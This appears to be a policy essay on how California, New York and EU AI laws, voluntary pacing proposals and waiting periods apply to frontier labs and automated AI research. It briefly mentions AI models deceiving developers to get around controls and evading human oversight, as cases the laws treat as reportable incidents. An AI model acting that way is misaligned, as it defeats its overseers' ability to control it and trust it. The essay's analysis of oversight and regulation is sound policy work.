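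In its notes on the April revision, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, and it has since used that freedom to postpone training its next model. But the old promise was supposed to hold even when the company's leaders did not want to pause.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use almost the same definitions, because New York amended its law to follow California's. Both set a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model, and both place the most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold.

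| Law | Threshold | Models used only inside the company | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered, on California's model | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | Unclear | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

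California law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from using the company's models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. These rules on internal use are the part of the law most relevant to automated research, because a laboratory's best research agents may never be sold. But the law lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

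The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal work that is not essential to a product, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the Act covers a powerful research agent used only inside the company that built it. The Act would probably not apply to a company that did not operate in Europe.

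### A new company with a billion dollars and no released model

Discovery Loop has raised $1.2 billion, has few customers and has not released a model. Its duties in California depend mainly on how much compute it has used to train any single model, which it has not disclosed.

| Position of the company | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Trains only models below 10²⁶ operations, or buys access to other companies' models | None |
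| Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations but keeps it inside the company | Report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who report dangers |
| Releases that model | Also publish a report on the model |
| Exceeds $500 million in annual revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and report on risks from internal use |

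The company could afford to cross the compute threshold. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The duties begin when a company starts such a training run.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself require Discovery Loop to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is too low and money from investors doesn't count as revenue. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or share an owner with it. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns far more than $500 million a year, but its revenue would count only if it controlled Discovery Loop. A minority stake would not normally give it control, and neither company has disclosed the size of the stake.

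The incident rule could still be useful. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, regardless of their revenue. But California can impose the law's civil penalties only on developers above the revenue threshold.

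Mirendil has disclosed that it spent less than $10 million on compute for Mirendil-Base. On the same assumptions about chips, that would buy at most about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the American threshold and somewhat below the European one. With more efficient chips, the model could have exceeded the European threshold. A company that retrains another developer's large open model is harder to classify, because SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run but is unclear about which company they are attributed to.

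These laws also set their thresholds by the computation used to train a single model, which is the wrong measure for this kind of company. Discovery Loop could spend hundreds of millions of dollars running agents and thousands of small experiments without training any model above 10²⁶ operations. If it rents its agents from a frontier developer, that developer has duties concerning its own model, but these laws do not require anyone to assess what Discovery Loop's research might lead to.

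Discovery Loop has not published a voluntary safety framework on its home page or in its December post. Recursive's founders have talked about safety methods in interviews, but that is different from publishing thresholds and stating what the company will do when a model crosses them.

A federal law would not necessarily change this. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The FRONTIER Act* provides for licensed independent organisations to verify developers' safety work. The discussion draft it came from applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue, and required twice-yearly audits only for those with at least $500 million, as *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* explains. If the final law kept the $50 million threshold, a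 well-funded research company with no revenue would be exempt even from reporting incidents.

### Proposals to slow the pace

The proposals of autumn 2026 would have companies or governments control the speed of AI progress. A document that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on 4 September called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify. It presented the framework as an addition to legislation, on the grounds that AI was likely to advance faster than lawmakers could act.

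Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of his own, which Chen (2026) covered in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. The three steps were:

1. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of AI.
3. The United States would work with China on AI safety but keep its limits on chip exports.

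OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of the new research companies signed it.

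At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a launch. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.

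The fourth part is a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Finally, regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. Amodei does not propose specific levels, which are the hardest part to agree on.

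This plan would address internal use much better than current laws do. But it would exempt smaller companies, so its effect on automated research would depend on how the law defined a frontier developer. A definition based on revenue would exclude Discovery Loop and perhaps its competitors.

### What companies had done by December

Anthropic has carried out part of the plan. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. This arrangement is separate from METR's eleven-week study of acceleration, which began earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that he also supported giving evaluators such access.

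Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and may postpone it further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

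Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had reported a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The METR researchers could in principle check the wait from inside the company, but this would be much more useful if they could publish a violation without Anthropic's permission.

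*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that the Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

A wait lengthens the generation time, which Ord considers very important. If research stopped during every wait, the four three-month generations in the earlier example would take almost 14 months with a 14-day wait and about 20 months with a 60-day wait, instead of a year.

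The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These numbers depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will improve, but the small effect is convincing because the previous model is usually only slightly worse than the new one.

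Four months would still give evaluators time to test a model before it helped to build its successor, but it is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would bring. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

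Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan depends on China agreeing to slow down and on each side being able to verify that the other has. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly about whether to try for a deal before accepting the race.

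### AI as a research tool and AI as its own designer

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the debate has confused two kinds of recursion. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he uses "weak recursion" for a technology that helps make more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. AI has helped improve AI in this way for years. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

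Ball accepts that METR found good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them to meet goals that managers had set. He adds that Anthropic has greatly increased the compute its agents run on, so the money and chips it can obtain would still limit its progress.

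He thinks even weak recursion could make AI capabilities grow faster in the coming year than ever before, and increase the danger in areas such as chemistry and biology. He therefore supports embedded evaluators, public reports of cases where companies lose control of a model, strong cybersecurity, and audits of safety practices.

But Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Progress in biology that could help someone make a weapon could also produce new medicines, and an AI that finds a software flaw may have found one that attackers already know about. Every frontier company also relies on AI for safety work, such as monitoring agents and studying how models behave, so a ban could leave these companies less able to control the models they already have. It would also do economic and military harm. Ball compares the fear of all recursion to a climate movement that began by opposing carbon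 emissions and ended up treating energy use itself as the problem.

But however useful strong recursion might be, Ball thinks it would be wrong to let AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. He supports laws worldwide to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact".

The main objection to drawing the line there is that weak recursion may quickly turn into strong recursion. According to The Indian Express, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That forecast could easily be wrong, since METR had little confidence in its finding that no bottleneck was near, and agents are still bad at choosing research questions. But even a modest chance of such a short transition is a problem for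 a rule that takes effect only when the transition is complete.

The boundary may also be hard to see. A laboratory would probably hand over its research gradually, with agents taking on longer tasks and staff checking a smaller share of the work, until the people nominally in charge could no longer tell whether a plan was sound. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner compared the versions and found that, a week later, Anthropic had added that this had already happened. A regulator could also fail to notice when people had come to control the research in name only.

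This objection weakens the case for waiting until strong recursion appears, but it does not defeat Ball's argument against banning AI as a research tool. Such a ban would stop useful work, including much of the safety research described earlier, because of something that may not happen soon. Amodei makes nearly the same distinction as Ball and still wants a speed limit on the weak kind, to keep it from becoming the strong kind unnoticed. A waiting period with an exemption for safety work would keep most of the benefits Ball describes, and the embedded evaluators he supports could enforce it. They could regularly choose some recent research decisions and ask the staff to explain them without help from AI. If the staff could not, people would already have lost the practical control that Ball wants the law to protect.
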